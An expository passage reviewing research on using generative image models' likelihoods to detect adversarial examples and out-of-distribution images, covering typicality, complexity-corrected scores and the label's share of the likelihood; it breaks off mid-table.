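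A model that produces bad samples can still be a good detector. Theis and colleagues showed that the mixture would classify photographs almost exactly as p does, because p(x) is vastly larger than 99 q(x) for a given photograph. The same reasoning applies to a likelihood test, since the scores of clean photographs all rise by about 4.61 nats and the threshold rises with them. White noise would still fail the test, because a uniform distribution over all images assigns every image 8 bits per dimension, compared with roughly 3 for a photograph under a good PixelCNN.

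A more worrying choice is a q that generates exactly the altered photographs an attacker would use. The mixture still loses at most 4.61 nats on clean photographs, but the attacked ones now score close to normal, so the test accepts them. The average likelihood of clean photographs, which training maximises and researchers report, would hardly change. So for any set of attacked images that some model can describe well, there is a detector that accepts them and has nearly the same benchmark score as the original.

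Ordinary training can produce a milder version of the same fault. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data from several separate clusters. Maximising the likelihood made the Gaussian wide enough to cover the data, but this also put a lot of probability where there was no data. Training this way penalises a model heavily for giving a real photograph almost no probability and very little for covering the gaps between photographs. That is reasonable for compressing photographs, but a detector needs the gaps to have low density. The "hole" that Li and colleagues suspected in their model of CIFAR-binary would be such a gap.

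### Measuring the error on features

One alternative is a perceptual loss, which applies squared error to features of an image instead of its pixels. It runs two images through a trained convolutional network and measures the distance between the network's activations at a chosen layer. Li and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2018) in which such distances agreed well with people's judgements of similarity. Dosovitskiy and Brox used a perceptual loss to train autoencoders in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016). On a set of 100,000 unlabelled photographs, their autoencoders learned codes that were much more useful for classification than codes learned with squared error on pixels.

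Larsen and colleagues took their features from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They replaced the VAE's Gaussian on pixels with a Gaussian on the activations of one discriminator layer. The model's faces became sharper, even away from the centre of the image. But the decoder of their combined VAE and GAN gave a far worse pixel likelihood on CIFAR-10 than a plain VAE did.

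A learned measure of similarity can also miss visible errors. When a version of the model used the discriminator's features but did not also train the decoder to fool the discriminator, it sometimes added noisy blue patterns to its reconstructions. Larsen and colleagues suspected that the feature distance could fall to zero for such patterns, so the decoder was not penalized for drawing them.

Li and colleagues tested their diagnosis with the variant of their classifiers that models VGG16 features. They tried features from two layers, the ninth convolutional layer (CONV9) and the first fully connected layer (FC1). The VAE's decoder reconstructed these activations instead of the pixels, which made the ten-class task feasible.

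Likelihood detection also improved for large perturbations. Against PGD at ε = 0.1, the marginal test detected 98.9% of successful attacks on GBZ with CONV9 features, compared with 14.3% for the pixel-based GBZ on CIFAR-binary. The next table gives results for GBZ with CONV9 features under two attacks.

| ε | PGD: accuracy | PGD: marginal detection | PGD: undetected success | FGSM: accuracy | FGSM: marginal detection | FGSM: undetected success |
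|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.1% | 19.2% | 31.4% | 81.6% | 13.7% | 15.9% |
| 0.02 | 38.3% | 60.3% | 24.5% | 74.1% | 17.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.05 | 24.2% | 96.7% | 2.5% | 58.5% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| 0.1 | 10.2% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 48.9% | 76.0% | 12.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 45.8% | 90.2% | 5.3% |

The likelihood is still based on squared error, so the improvement suggests that a Gaussian can work when the error is measured on features instead of pixels, possibly because VGG16 amplifies the attack. A change of 0.05 per pixel is small compared with the pixel reconstruction error, but if it is enough to change VGG16's answer, it may shift the activations by much more than the decoder's usual error on them. However, the experiment also changed several other things. The features came from a network that had learned from the labels, the decoder had a different architecture, and the task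 had ten classes instead of two.

The marginal test was weakest against changes too small to see. At ε = 0.01, about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale, nearly a third of PGD attacks succeeded undetected. The pixel-based generative classifiers were still 95–98% accurate at this ε, although on the easier two-class task. The new classifiers seem to have inherited some of VGG16's sensitivity to tiny changes by using its features.

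The high detection rates for PGD at larger ε also overstate the protection the test gives. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.05 can change it by only 0.01, which raises the undetected success rate from 2.5% to 31.4%. FGSM, usually the weaker attack, gets 29.7% of its images through at ε = 0.05. The test probably detects PGD so easily because PGD pushes the activations further than necessary.

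The choice of layer also mattered. With FC1 features, GBZ had only 6.1% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02, and its marginal test detected 22.2% of the successful attacks. As a result, 73% of all attacks succeeded undetected, compared with 24.5% with CONV9. FC1 is the later layer, and by that point VGG16 may already have made the attacked image's features resemble those of an ordinary member of the wrong class. However, the marginal test detected FGSM attacks at small ε more often with FC1 than with CONV9.

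With CONV9 features, the KL test detected at least 86% of successful FGSM, PGD and MIM attacks on GBZ at every ε. This result does little to test the diagnosis, because the KL test does not use likelihood. At ε = 0.01, it also detected 93.9% of successful PGD attacks on the plain VGG16.

When the likelihood is computed on features instead of pixels, two photographs with the same CONV9 features get the same score and the same label, however different they look to a person. An attacker could search for a slight change to a photograph of a frog that makes its features match those of a typical airplane. The classifier would then label the frog "airplane", and the altered photograph would pass the likelihood tests. Li and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with access to the whole system might manage this, because distances between features do not match human vision perfectly.

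## Why can a model give higher likelihood to images it was never trained on?

A likelihood test assumes that a model assigns low likelihood to unfamiliar images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this assumption can fail for whole datasets. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. This happens largely because likelihood depends heavily on how smooth and simple an image is, and photographs of house numbers are simpler than photographs of frogs or trucks. Researchers disagree about whether a better model would fix the problem.

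### House numbers under a model of photographs

The house numbers come from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), whose colour images are 32×32, like CIFAR-10's. They are out-of-distribution for a model trained on CIFAR-10, meaning they come from a different source than its training data. Nalisnick and colleagues ran the same comparison on greyscale images, training on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and using MNIST digits as the out-of-distribution set. The table gives Glow's averages on test images, where lower means more probable.

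| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

Under the CIFAR-10 model, the average SVHN house-number image takes about 3,300 fewer bits to encode than the average CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods is higher, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. SVHN images even have a higher average likelihood than the photographs the model was trained on, which average 3.386 bits per dimension.

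Other pairs gave similar results. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet, a large, varied set of photographs, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) than to ImageNet, by a wide margin for SVHN and a modest one for the other two. However, the effect ran in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST than to MNIST.

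The type of model made little difference. PixelCNNs and VAEs also gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, and to MNIST than to FashionMNIST. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the gap, and stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for the cause in the two terms of a flow's log-likelihood: the log-density of the vector z that the flow computes from the image, and the volume term, which corrects for stretching. SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the first term and much higher on the second, so the volume term seemed to be the cause. But SVHN still got higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 when they trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image.

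### What low contrast explains

The constant-volume version is simple enough to analyse. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated log p(x) by a quadratic function around the average image. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average image, so the linear terms nearly cancel, and what remains depends on how far each dataset's pixels spread around that average:

average log p(SVHN) − average log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ (1 / 2s²) × Σ a_c² × (V_c(CIFAR-10) − V_c(SVHN))

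The sum runs over the three colour channels. V_c is the variance of the pixel values in channel c, summed over all 1,024 positions, s² is the variance of the Gaussian for z, and a_c depends on the flow's weights. The variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. SVHN's are smaller in all three channels, which is what Nalisnick and colleagues mean when they say it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Because the weights enter only as squares, the formula predicts that SVHN will get the higher likelihood whatever the flow has learned.

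The formula also predicts the one-way pattern, since CIFAR-10 has the larger variance whichever dataset the model trains on. It fits the ImageNet results too, because ImageNet has the highest variance of these datasets and SVHN the lowest. In a direct test, reducing the contrast of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving their pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets. A uniform mid-grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, far better than real photographs would on average.

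Variance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the formula leaves out how neighbouring pixels vary together. A smooth image and a noisy one can have similar variance but very different likelihoods. Glow gave random images 15.8 bits per dimension. If their pixel values were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the variance per channel would be about 85. With equal weights on the three channels, the formula would then have noise lose about twice as much log-likelihood as SVHN gains, but it lost more than 11 times as much. The comparison is rough, since those scores come from the ordinary Glow and the formula describes the constant-volume one.

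### High density, low probability

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it gives house numbers a high density. The follow-up paper *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed that this mismatch between density and samples is a general feature of high-dimensional distributions.

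A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, but its samples almost never fall near there. The log-density at a point is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. That squared distance averages 3,072 for a random sample, so the log-density is 3,072 / 2 = 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample. Almost all samples lie in a thin shell about √3,072, or 55, from the centre, because the region near the centre has so little volume. A ball of half that radius has only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the full ball's volume. The density inside it is at most e¹⁵³⁶ (about 2²²¹⁶) times the density at the shell, so the chance that a sample lands in it is below 2⁻⁸⁵⁶.

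The shell is the Gaussian's typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall. If image models behave the same way, house numbers and grey squares could be like points near the centre, which have high density but are almost never generated. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) presents another outlier test based on the same observation that the typical set and the high-density region may not coincide.

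*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari et al., 2024) explains the mismatch in terms of volume. The probability of a small region is roughly its density times its volume. If one region is half as wide as another in each of 1,000 directions, it can be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as dense without being any more probable. The number of directions in which an image can vary and remain the same kind of image is its local intrinsic dimension, which may be low for simple images. For example, a blank wall can get lighter or darker, but most other changes would add texture.

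Kamkari and colleagues' detector therefore uses two thresholds, one for likelihood and one for local dimension, and clearly outperformed likelihood alone. However, the estimator they used for diffusion models and more established estimators give very different dimensions for image datasets. They think the detector works anyway because it only needs to rank images by dimension.

### The typicality test

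Nalisnick and colleagues turned their explanation into a test that works on a batch of M images:

reject the batch if | average of −log p(x) over the batch − H | > ε

Here H is the model's entropy, the average of −log p(x) over its own samples, and ε is a tolerance, not a perturbation size. The test rejects a batch if its average likelihood is too high or too low. To set ε, the researchers repeatedly drew batches from clean images held back from training and chose a value at which about 99% of those batches passed.

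The next table shows the share of out-of-distribution batches that the test rejected. The test wrongly rejected 1% to 5% of batches from the training source. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training data | Other source | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
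| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because averaging 25 scores makes the random variation five times smaller without changing the difference between the two sources. Averaging can reveal that a camera has started to send a new kind of image, but it doesn't help a defender who must decide on one suspicious image at a time.

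In the PixelCNN row, the likelihoods for clothing and letters overlapped almost perfectly, so no test based on likelihood alone could separate them, however large the batch. The same thing happened with a Glow model trained on CelebA faces and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

In preliminary experiments, Nalisnick and colleagues got markedly better detection when they estimated H by averaging over the training images instead of samples from the model. This also fits poorly with the typical-set explanation, which implies that the model's own samples should give the best estimate. The result suggests that the training images did not have the same likelihoods as the model's samples, which points to an imperfect model.

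### A second threshold for single images

Li and colleagues' marginal test rejects an image only if its likelihood is too low, so it would accept most house numbers if its model behaved like these. The second threshold they suggested, but did not test, applies the same idea as the typicality test to one image:

reject x if −log p(x) > d + ασ or −log p(x) < d − ασ

where d, σ and α mean the same as in the marginal test. With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and scores that follow a bell curve, the one-sided limit for a 5% false-positive rate is about 116.5. To keep that rate with two limits, α has to rise to 1.96, and the test then accepts scores from 80.4 to 119.6. An attacked image with a score of 118 would fail the one-sided test and pass the two-sided one.

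A defender who worries mainly about low likelihoods could split the false positives unevenly. Allowing 4% at the low-likelihood end and 1% at the high-likelihood end would give limits of about 117.5 and 76.7, respectively. The test would remain almost as strict on low likelihoods as the original, but at the high end it would reject only images with extremely high likelihoods.

The typicality results suggest roughly how well the second threshold would work. With Glow, the typicality test flagged only 42% of two-image batches of house numbers at a false-positive rate of 1%. Single images vary more than pairs, so a test on one image at that rate would probably miss more than half of the house numbers. A rate of 5% would catch more.

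### Simple images need fewer bits

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the high likelihoods with a standard identity. If images come from a distribution q and the model's distribution is p, then

E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The left side is the average log-likelihood of the images. H(q) is their entropy, the average code length under the best possible compressor for them. KL(q‖p) is the extra length from using a compressor built for p instead. House numbers can therefore get a higher average log-likelihood than photographs if they are so much simpler that their lower entropy outweighs the extra length from using the wrong model.

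Glow's scores give a rough idea of both amounts. SVHN images need 2.057 bits per dimension under the Glow trained on SVHN and 2.389 under the one trained on CIFAR-10, so using the CIFAR-10 model adds about 0.33. When each dataset has its own model, CIFAR-10 needs 1.41 more than SVHN. Subtracting 0.33 from 1.41 leaves the observed gap of about 1.08. For MNIST, using the FashionMNIST model adds 0.57, but MNIST needs 1.70 less than FashionMNIST when each has its own model. These are only estimates, because a trained model's average is an upper limit on the entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, since entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

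They also showed when a gap between average scores will hold for most individual images. If the average gap is μ and the combined standard deviation of the two sets of scores is σ, a random house-number image scores higher than a random photograph with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². With a gap of 3,300 bits and a standard deviation of, for example, 1,500 bits, that probability is at least 79%.

The typicality test corrects for the entropy of the training data but not for the entropy of the new images. So if new images are simpler than the training data but fit the model worse by about the same amount, the two effects cancel and their likelihoods look normal. This may have happened with the faces and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

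### Subtracting an image's complexity

We can check the entropy explanation with an ordinary compression program, because nobody fitted it to either dataset. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, report that the lossless image format FLIF needs 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for SVHN. That gap of 1.26 is larger than Glow's. House numbers are also easier to compress with general methods, so their high likelihood is not peculiar to Glow.

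Serrà and colleagues (2020) used this to correct the likelihood. They subtract the size of the compressed file from the number of bits the model needs:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the file size in bits. A high score means that the model does poorly on the image given how simple the image is.

This score is a likelihood ratio, since a compressor implicitly assigns probability 2^(−L(x)) to an image. Other ratios replace the compressor with a second generative model r and compare log p(x) with log r(x). Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem showed why this helps. When one averages the difference over images from q, the entropy cancels:

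E_q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

What remains is how much better p fits the images than r does.

Researchers usually compare such scores by AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution image gets a more suspicious score than a random image from the training source. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the out-of-distribution image nearly always gets the less suspicious score. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh collected the figures in the table, mostly from the original papers, so the underlying models differ. Omniglot is a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

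| Score | FashionMNIST against MNIST | FashionMNIST against Omniglot | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN likelihood | 0.074 | 0.361 | 0.113 | 0.602 |
| PixelCNN corrected by FLIF | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.535 |
| Ratio to a background model | 0.997 | – | 0.912 | – |
| Ratio to a local model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.949 |

The complexity correction reverses the failure on SVHN but helps little on CelebA. Results from Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10, may explain why. The model uses 1.07 fewer bits per dimension than FLIF on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 fewer on SVHN, so SVHN is the poorer fit by this measure. On CelebA it uses 1.11 fewer, almost the same saving as on CIFAR-10.

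The correction can also make detection worse. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) tested it on a VAE trained on FashionMNIST. For MNIST, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.165 to 0.932. For random noise and for LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes, plain likelihood had a perfect AUROC of 1.000, and the correction lowered it to 0.490 and 0.508. The model gives noise a low likelihood, but a compressor also needs many bits for noise, so subtracting the file size cancels the signal that plain likelihood had detected.

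The background model in the table is a second generative model that Ren and colleagues trained on randomly perturbed copies of the training images. The perturbation is meant to destroy the object and leave general background statistics intact. But *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods which train on perturbed images as stand-in outliers fail for certain datasets. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik) defends likelihood ratios as a principled method. Even so, the ratio singles out images that r describes well compared with p, so choosing r amounts to guessing what the unfamiliar images will look like.

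### Neighbouring pixels carry most of the score

Entropy explains how a simple dataset can get a higher likelihood than the training data, but not why a model trained on images of frogs and trucks fits images of house numbers so well. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and transformations that are not specific to the training images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in nearly all photographs, whatever they show. The researchers could push a flow towards learning what the images depict by changing its architecture.

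Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh tested the same idea with a local PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from only the 24 earlier pixels within three rows and three columns of it. Its samples have plausible texture but no recognisable content. The next table compares the local model with a full PixelCNN, in bits per dimension.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
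| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

What the full model learned about the wider layout of CIFAR-10 photographs improves its log-likelihood on them by only 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits out of 9,600, and gives no improvement on the house numbers in SVHN. Dividing the full model's probability by a local model's isolates this difference, because it removes most of what all photographs share. The resulting ratio is higher for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN or CelebA.

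The effect of neighbourhood size supports this account. For models trained on FashionMNIST, extending the neighbourhood from two pixels to five improved the score on clothing from 2.93 to 2.88, but made the score on MNIST digits slightly worse, from 1.48 to 1.51, because wider patterns in clothing do not carry over to digits.

The local-feature explanation is incomplete without the entropy one. Shared texture explains why SVHN's likelihood drops so little under a CIFAR-10 model, but SVHN gets a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 because its texture is smoother. CelebA shares the same local features, yet its average likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model is lower than CIFAR-10's.

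### A Gaussian with one centre

Most VAEs and flows use a single round Gaussian as their prior, the distribution they assume for the hidden code or vector before seeing an image. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) argues that this prior suits real data badly, because a dataset such as FashionMNIST contains separate clusters of shirts, shoes and bags. A smooth, invertible function cannot split one connected region into several separate ones, so areas of high density remain between the clusters.

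The effect appeared in a two-dimensional experiment, where high-dimensional geometry cannot be responsible. The data formed two clusters, and the out-of-distribution points lay in the gap between them. A flow with one Gaussian as its prior gave the data an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and the points in the gap −4.87, which is nearly as high. With two Gaussians in the prior, the average in the gap fell to −40.11.

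Kamoi and Kobayashi trained image models on only the trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST and assigned each class its own Gaussian. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,648 to 2,822 for a VAE and from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow, so both models correctly assigned the digits low likelihood. Training with one Gaussian on one type of clothing did not have this effect, so the separation between the Gaussians seems to matter, not just the simplicity of the data each one describes.

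The method requires someone to sort the training images into tight, widely separated clusters in advance. Kamoi and Kobayashi found even a single CIFAR-10 class too varied to form one, so they used a cluster of airplane images and a cluster of deer images, but the improvement on SVHN was still limited for Glow. PixelCNNs have no Gaussian prior but fail in the same way, so the prior can be at most one of several causes.

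### Is the model wrong, or is density the wrong measure?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that high likelihoods for unfamiliar images come from misestimation by the models. They also question whether the out-of-distribution images that matter lie in high-density regions of the true distribution. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem say this position assumes that in-distribution and out-of-distribution images do not overlap. Under that assumption, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a density of zero, so KL(q‖p) would be infinite and lower entropy could not offset it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that real models' failure to assign zero density suggests poor fit is part of the problem.

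Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which out-of-distribution inputs are relevant. For example, if a fixed test accepts 95% of ordinary photographs, someone can assemble a different dataset entirely from images it accepts, and the test will fail to detect any of them.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a perfect model would not be enough either. Their starting point is that whether an image is unusual should not depend on how a file stores it, as long as no information is lost. Density does depend on this. If an invertible function converts x into z, then

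density of z = density of x / |J|

where J is the Jacobian determinant, the same correction that a flow uses. Stretching a region spreads its probability more thinly.

A change of brightness scale shows how large the effect can be. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and someone replaces each value x with x^(1/2.2), a curve similar to those that many image files use. Compare a bright image, in which every value is 0.8, with a dark one, in which every value is 0.1. The new scale raises the density of the bright image relative to the dark one by

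(1 − 1/2.2) × log₂(0.8 / 0.1) = 1.64 bits per dimension

This exceeds the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow, and the images still show exactly the same thing.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that, under weak conditions, an invertible function can make any distribution uniform. In one dimension, replacing each value with its percentile does this. Every point then has the same density, so a likelihood threshold cannot separate any points, and the typicality test accepts everything. They also describe how to build a function that gives each point any chosen density by altering a single dimension. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because the conversion divides both densities by the same |J|.

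The argument about coordinates applies to continuous densities, but the PixelCNNs that Nalisnick and colleagues trained assign a probability to each of the 256 possible pixel values, and relabelling those values leaves the probabilities unchanged. These models still gave higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the images they were trained on, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the main cause of their failure.

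Le Lan and Dinh also assume that the true density is above zero everywhere, whereas those who blame the models assume that the training data and the unfamiliar images don't overlap. This is their main disagreement. A density of zero stays zero after any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so without overlap a perfect model would reject every house number in any coordinates. With even a little overlap, the ranking of images by density depends on the coordinates. Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so experiments on trained models cannot settle which assumption is right. They do show that current models could easily be wrong, since changing the architecture or the prior changes how they score unfamiliar images.

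### Why adversarial examples are a different case

House numbers look nothing like frogs, and they weren't chosen to deceive a classifier. For an adversarial example, the relevant comparison is between the altered photograph and the original, not between two datasets. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the PixelCNN gave attacked photographs lower likelihoods than clean ones, although PixelCNNs trained on the same dataset give house numbers higher likelihoods than the dataset's own images.

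The model's sensitivity to neighbouring pixels can explain both results. A careless attack adds speckle, which breaks up smooth areas and makes each pixel harder to predict from those around it. House numbers are smoother than most photographs, so their pixels are easier to predict. To some extent, a likelihood test of this kind detects unexpected noise.

An attacker who knows this can try to keep the texture smooth, or reduce contrast elsewhere to offset the added noise. Moving pixel values slightly towards mid-grey raises the likelihood, and a small shift fits within the usual limit on ε. Uesato and colleagues' attack produced adversarial examples that were more probable than the original photographs. It may have done so through changes like these, but their results do not show which features of the images changed.

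A second threshold that rejects very high likelihoods would do little to stop such an attacker. The original photograph usually has a normal likelihood, so the attacker only has to keep the likelihood near that value while altering the image, and can add a penalty for likelihoods that rise too high. The threshold is more useful against blank, blurred or otherwise simple images that reach the classifier by accident.

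A high AUROC on SVHN is also weak evidence that a corrected score would detect attacks, because nobody optimised the house numbers to evade detection. An attacker can still compute and differentiate a ratio of two models' likelihoods. Dividing by a local model's likelihood makes the score depend mainly on the wider layout of the image, where evidence about the object is more likely to be. But that layout accounts for only about 400 bits in an average CIFAR-10 photograph, and the class label accounts for far fewer.

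## Would a nearly perfect generative classifier catch every attack?

A nearly perfect generative classifier would not necessarily catch every attack. Fetaya and colleagues constructed an example in which the classifier matches the true distribution of inputs and labels almost exactly, yet an attacker can slightly alter nearly half of all inputs so that the classifier confidently mislabels them and the likelihood tests still accept them. They also trained generative classifiers on real images, and on CIFAR-10 an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector succeeded every time. In both cases, the model's average likelihood on clean data was almost no help in predicting how it would label slightly altered inputs.

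### The label's share of the likelihood

A joint log-likelihood is the sum of log p(x), which depends on how well the model describes the image, and log p(y|x), which depends on how well it predicts the label. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every label a probability of 10% loses log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per image on the label term, while a model that always predicts the right label with certainty loses nothing. Fetaya and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 model needed 3.53 bits per dimension, which is about 10,800 bits per image. Going from pure guessing to perfect labels would improve that total by 0.03%, or 0.001 bits per dimension, and a slightly better model of grass texture could easily improve it by more.

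Maximum likelihood training therefore gives a model little reason to get labels right. Fetaya and colleagues' conditional version of Glow, which has a separate Gaussian for each class, labelled only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They raised this to 84.0% by changing the training objective and the prior. The new objective divides the image term by the number of pixel values, D:

loss = −log p(x|y) / D − log p(y|x)

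With D = 3,072, the label has about 3,000 times as much weight relative to the pixels as under plain likelihood. The new prior reserves a small part of the vector z for the class, so most of z can describe the rest of the image.

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) encountered the same problem and described its cause in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. Plain likelihood pulls each image's z towards the centre of its own class, but nothing pushes it away from the other centres. The centres tend to collapse together, and the model's description of an image then depends little on its class. Giving the label term more weight pushes z away from the other centres. The table shows the effect of this change on their flow and on a PixelCNN++ that Fetaya and colleagues trained.

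| Model | Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, Fetaya and colleagues | Plain likelihood | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| | Extra weight on the label | 85.8% | 3.34 |
| Flow, Ardizzone and colleagues | Plain likelihood | 38.3% | 4.81 |
| | Extra weight on the label | 89.7% | 5.25 |

In both cases, the extra weight more than doubled the accuracy but made the likelihood worse. The PixelCNN++ with the best likelihood in the table labelled only a quarter of the images correctly.

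This trade-off is common but not inevitable. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) trained a diffusion model for likelihood, with the label as an extra input, and reached 95.0% accuracy at 3.11 bits per dimension. A model can therefore learn the correct labels even when training rewards them only slightly, but a good likelihood isn't evidence that it has learned them.

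### A wrong label can have a normal logit

The logit test assumes that an attacked image's logit for the wrong label is far below normal. This holds only if the gap between the logits for the right and wrong labels is large compared with the ordinary variation between images. But a classifier can be extremely confident with a much smaller gap.

With ten classes, a classifier is at least 1 − 10⁻⁵ confident in a label if its logit leads every other logit by

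log(10 × 10⁵) ≈ 13.8 nats

Fetaya and colleagues report this gap as about 6, which matches base-10 logarithms. That is about 20 bits, or 0.0065 bits per dimension. Widening the gap would barely improve the training likelihood, because at this confidence the label adds only 0.00001 nats to the loss.

The variation between photographs is far larger. Fetaya and colleagues' detector rejected CIFAR-10 images above 4 bits per dimension, which included 21.4% of real test images. That limit is about 1,000 nats worse than the average of 3.53 bits per dimension, so the scores of ordinary photographs differ by hundreds of nats or more. Much of this variation is unrelated to class, since simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods whatever they show.

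An unaltered photograph of a cat might have an average score of 7,516 nats for "cat". If the classifier is 99.999% confident, the score for "dog" may be 13.8 nats worse, at about 7,530. The detector's limit is about 8,517 nats, so the photograph would pass a logit test with either label. To make the classifier equally confident in "dog", an attacker has to shift the difference between the two logits by about 28 nats, while the score can get worse by about 1,000 nats before the test flags the image.

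Given a photograph of a cat, a perfect model of photographs might well put the logit for "dog" thousands of nats below the logit for "cat". But a model with a gap of 14 nats would have almost the same average likelihood on correctly labelled photographs.

### Blends of two images

Fetaya and colleagues also tested whether their models assigned low likelihood to the space between classes. They took two real images from different classes and blended them pixel by pixel:

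x_α = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₀

As α goes from 0 to 1, the first image fades into the second. A blend of a frog and a truck is not an ordinary photograph, so a good model should assign it a low likelihood. The researchers checked 100 blends for each pair, using only pairs in which both original images were correctly classified and accepted by the detector.

On MNIST, the likelihood fell as the blend moved away from either digit, and the classifier's confidence in both classes dropped. The detector accepted every blend in 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend in all 1,179 pairs. The blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real photographs, and the prediction changed smoothly from one class to the other.

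The CIFAR-10 threshold was unusually strict. It accepted only 78.6% of real test images, while Li and colleagues set theirs to accept 95% of clean training images. The detector rejected about one in five real photographs but none of the blends. A looser, more practical threshold would only let more images through.

Lower contrast probably explains part of this result. An equal blend of two unrelated images with the same variance has half that variance, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that reducing contrast raises the likelihood of photographs. Blending MNIST digits also lowers contrast, but it turns black and white strokes into grey ones, which are rare in that dataset.

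### Digits on photographic backgrounds

CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in many ways, so Fetaya and colleagues built a dataset that differs from MNIST mainly in its backgrounds. They replaced the black background of each MNIST digit with a greyscale CIFAR-10 photograph. The same pixels still identify the digit, so classification remains easy, but the model now also has to describe a photograph. Blurring the backgrounds removed fine detail and made them easier to model.

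| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
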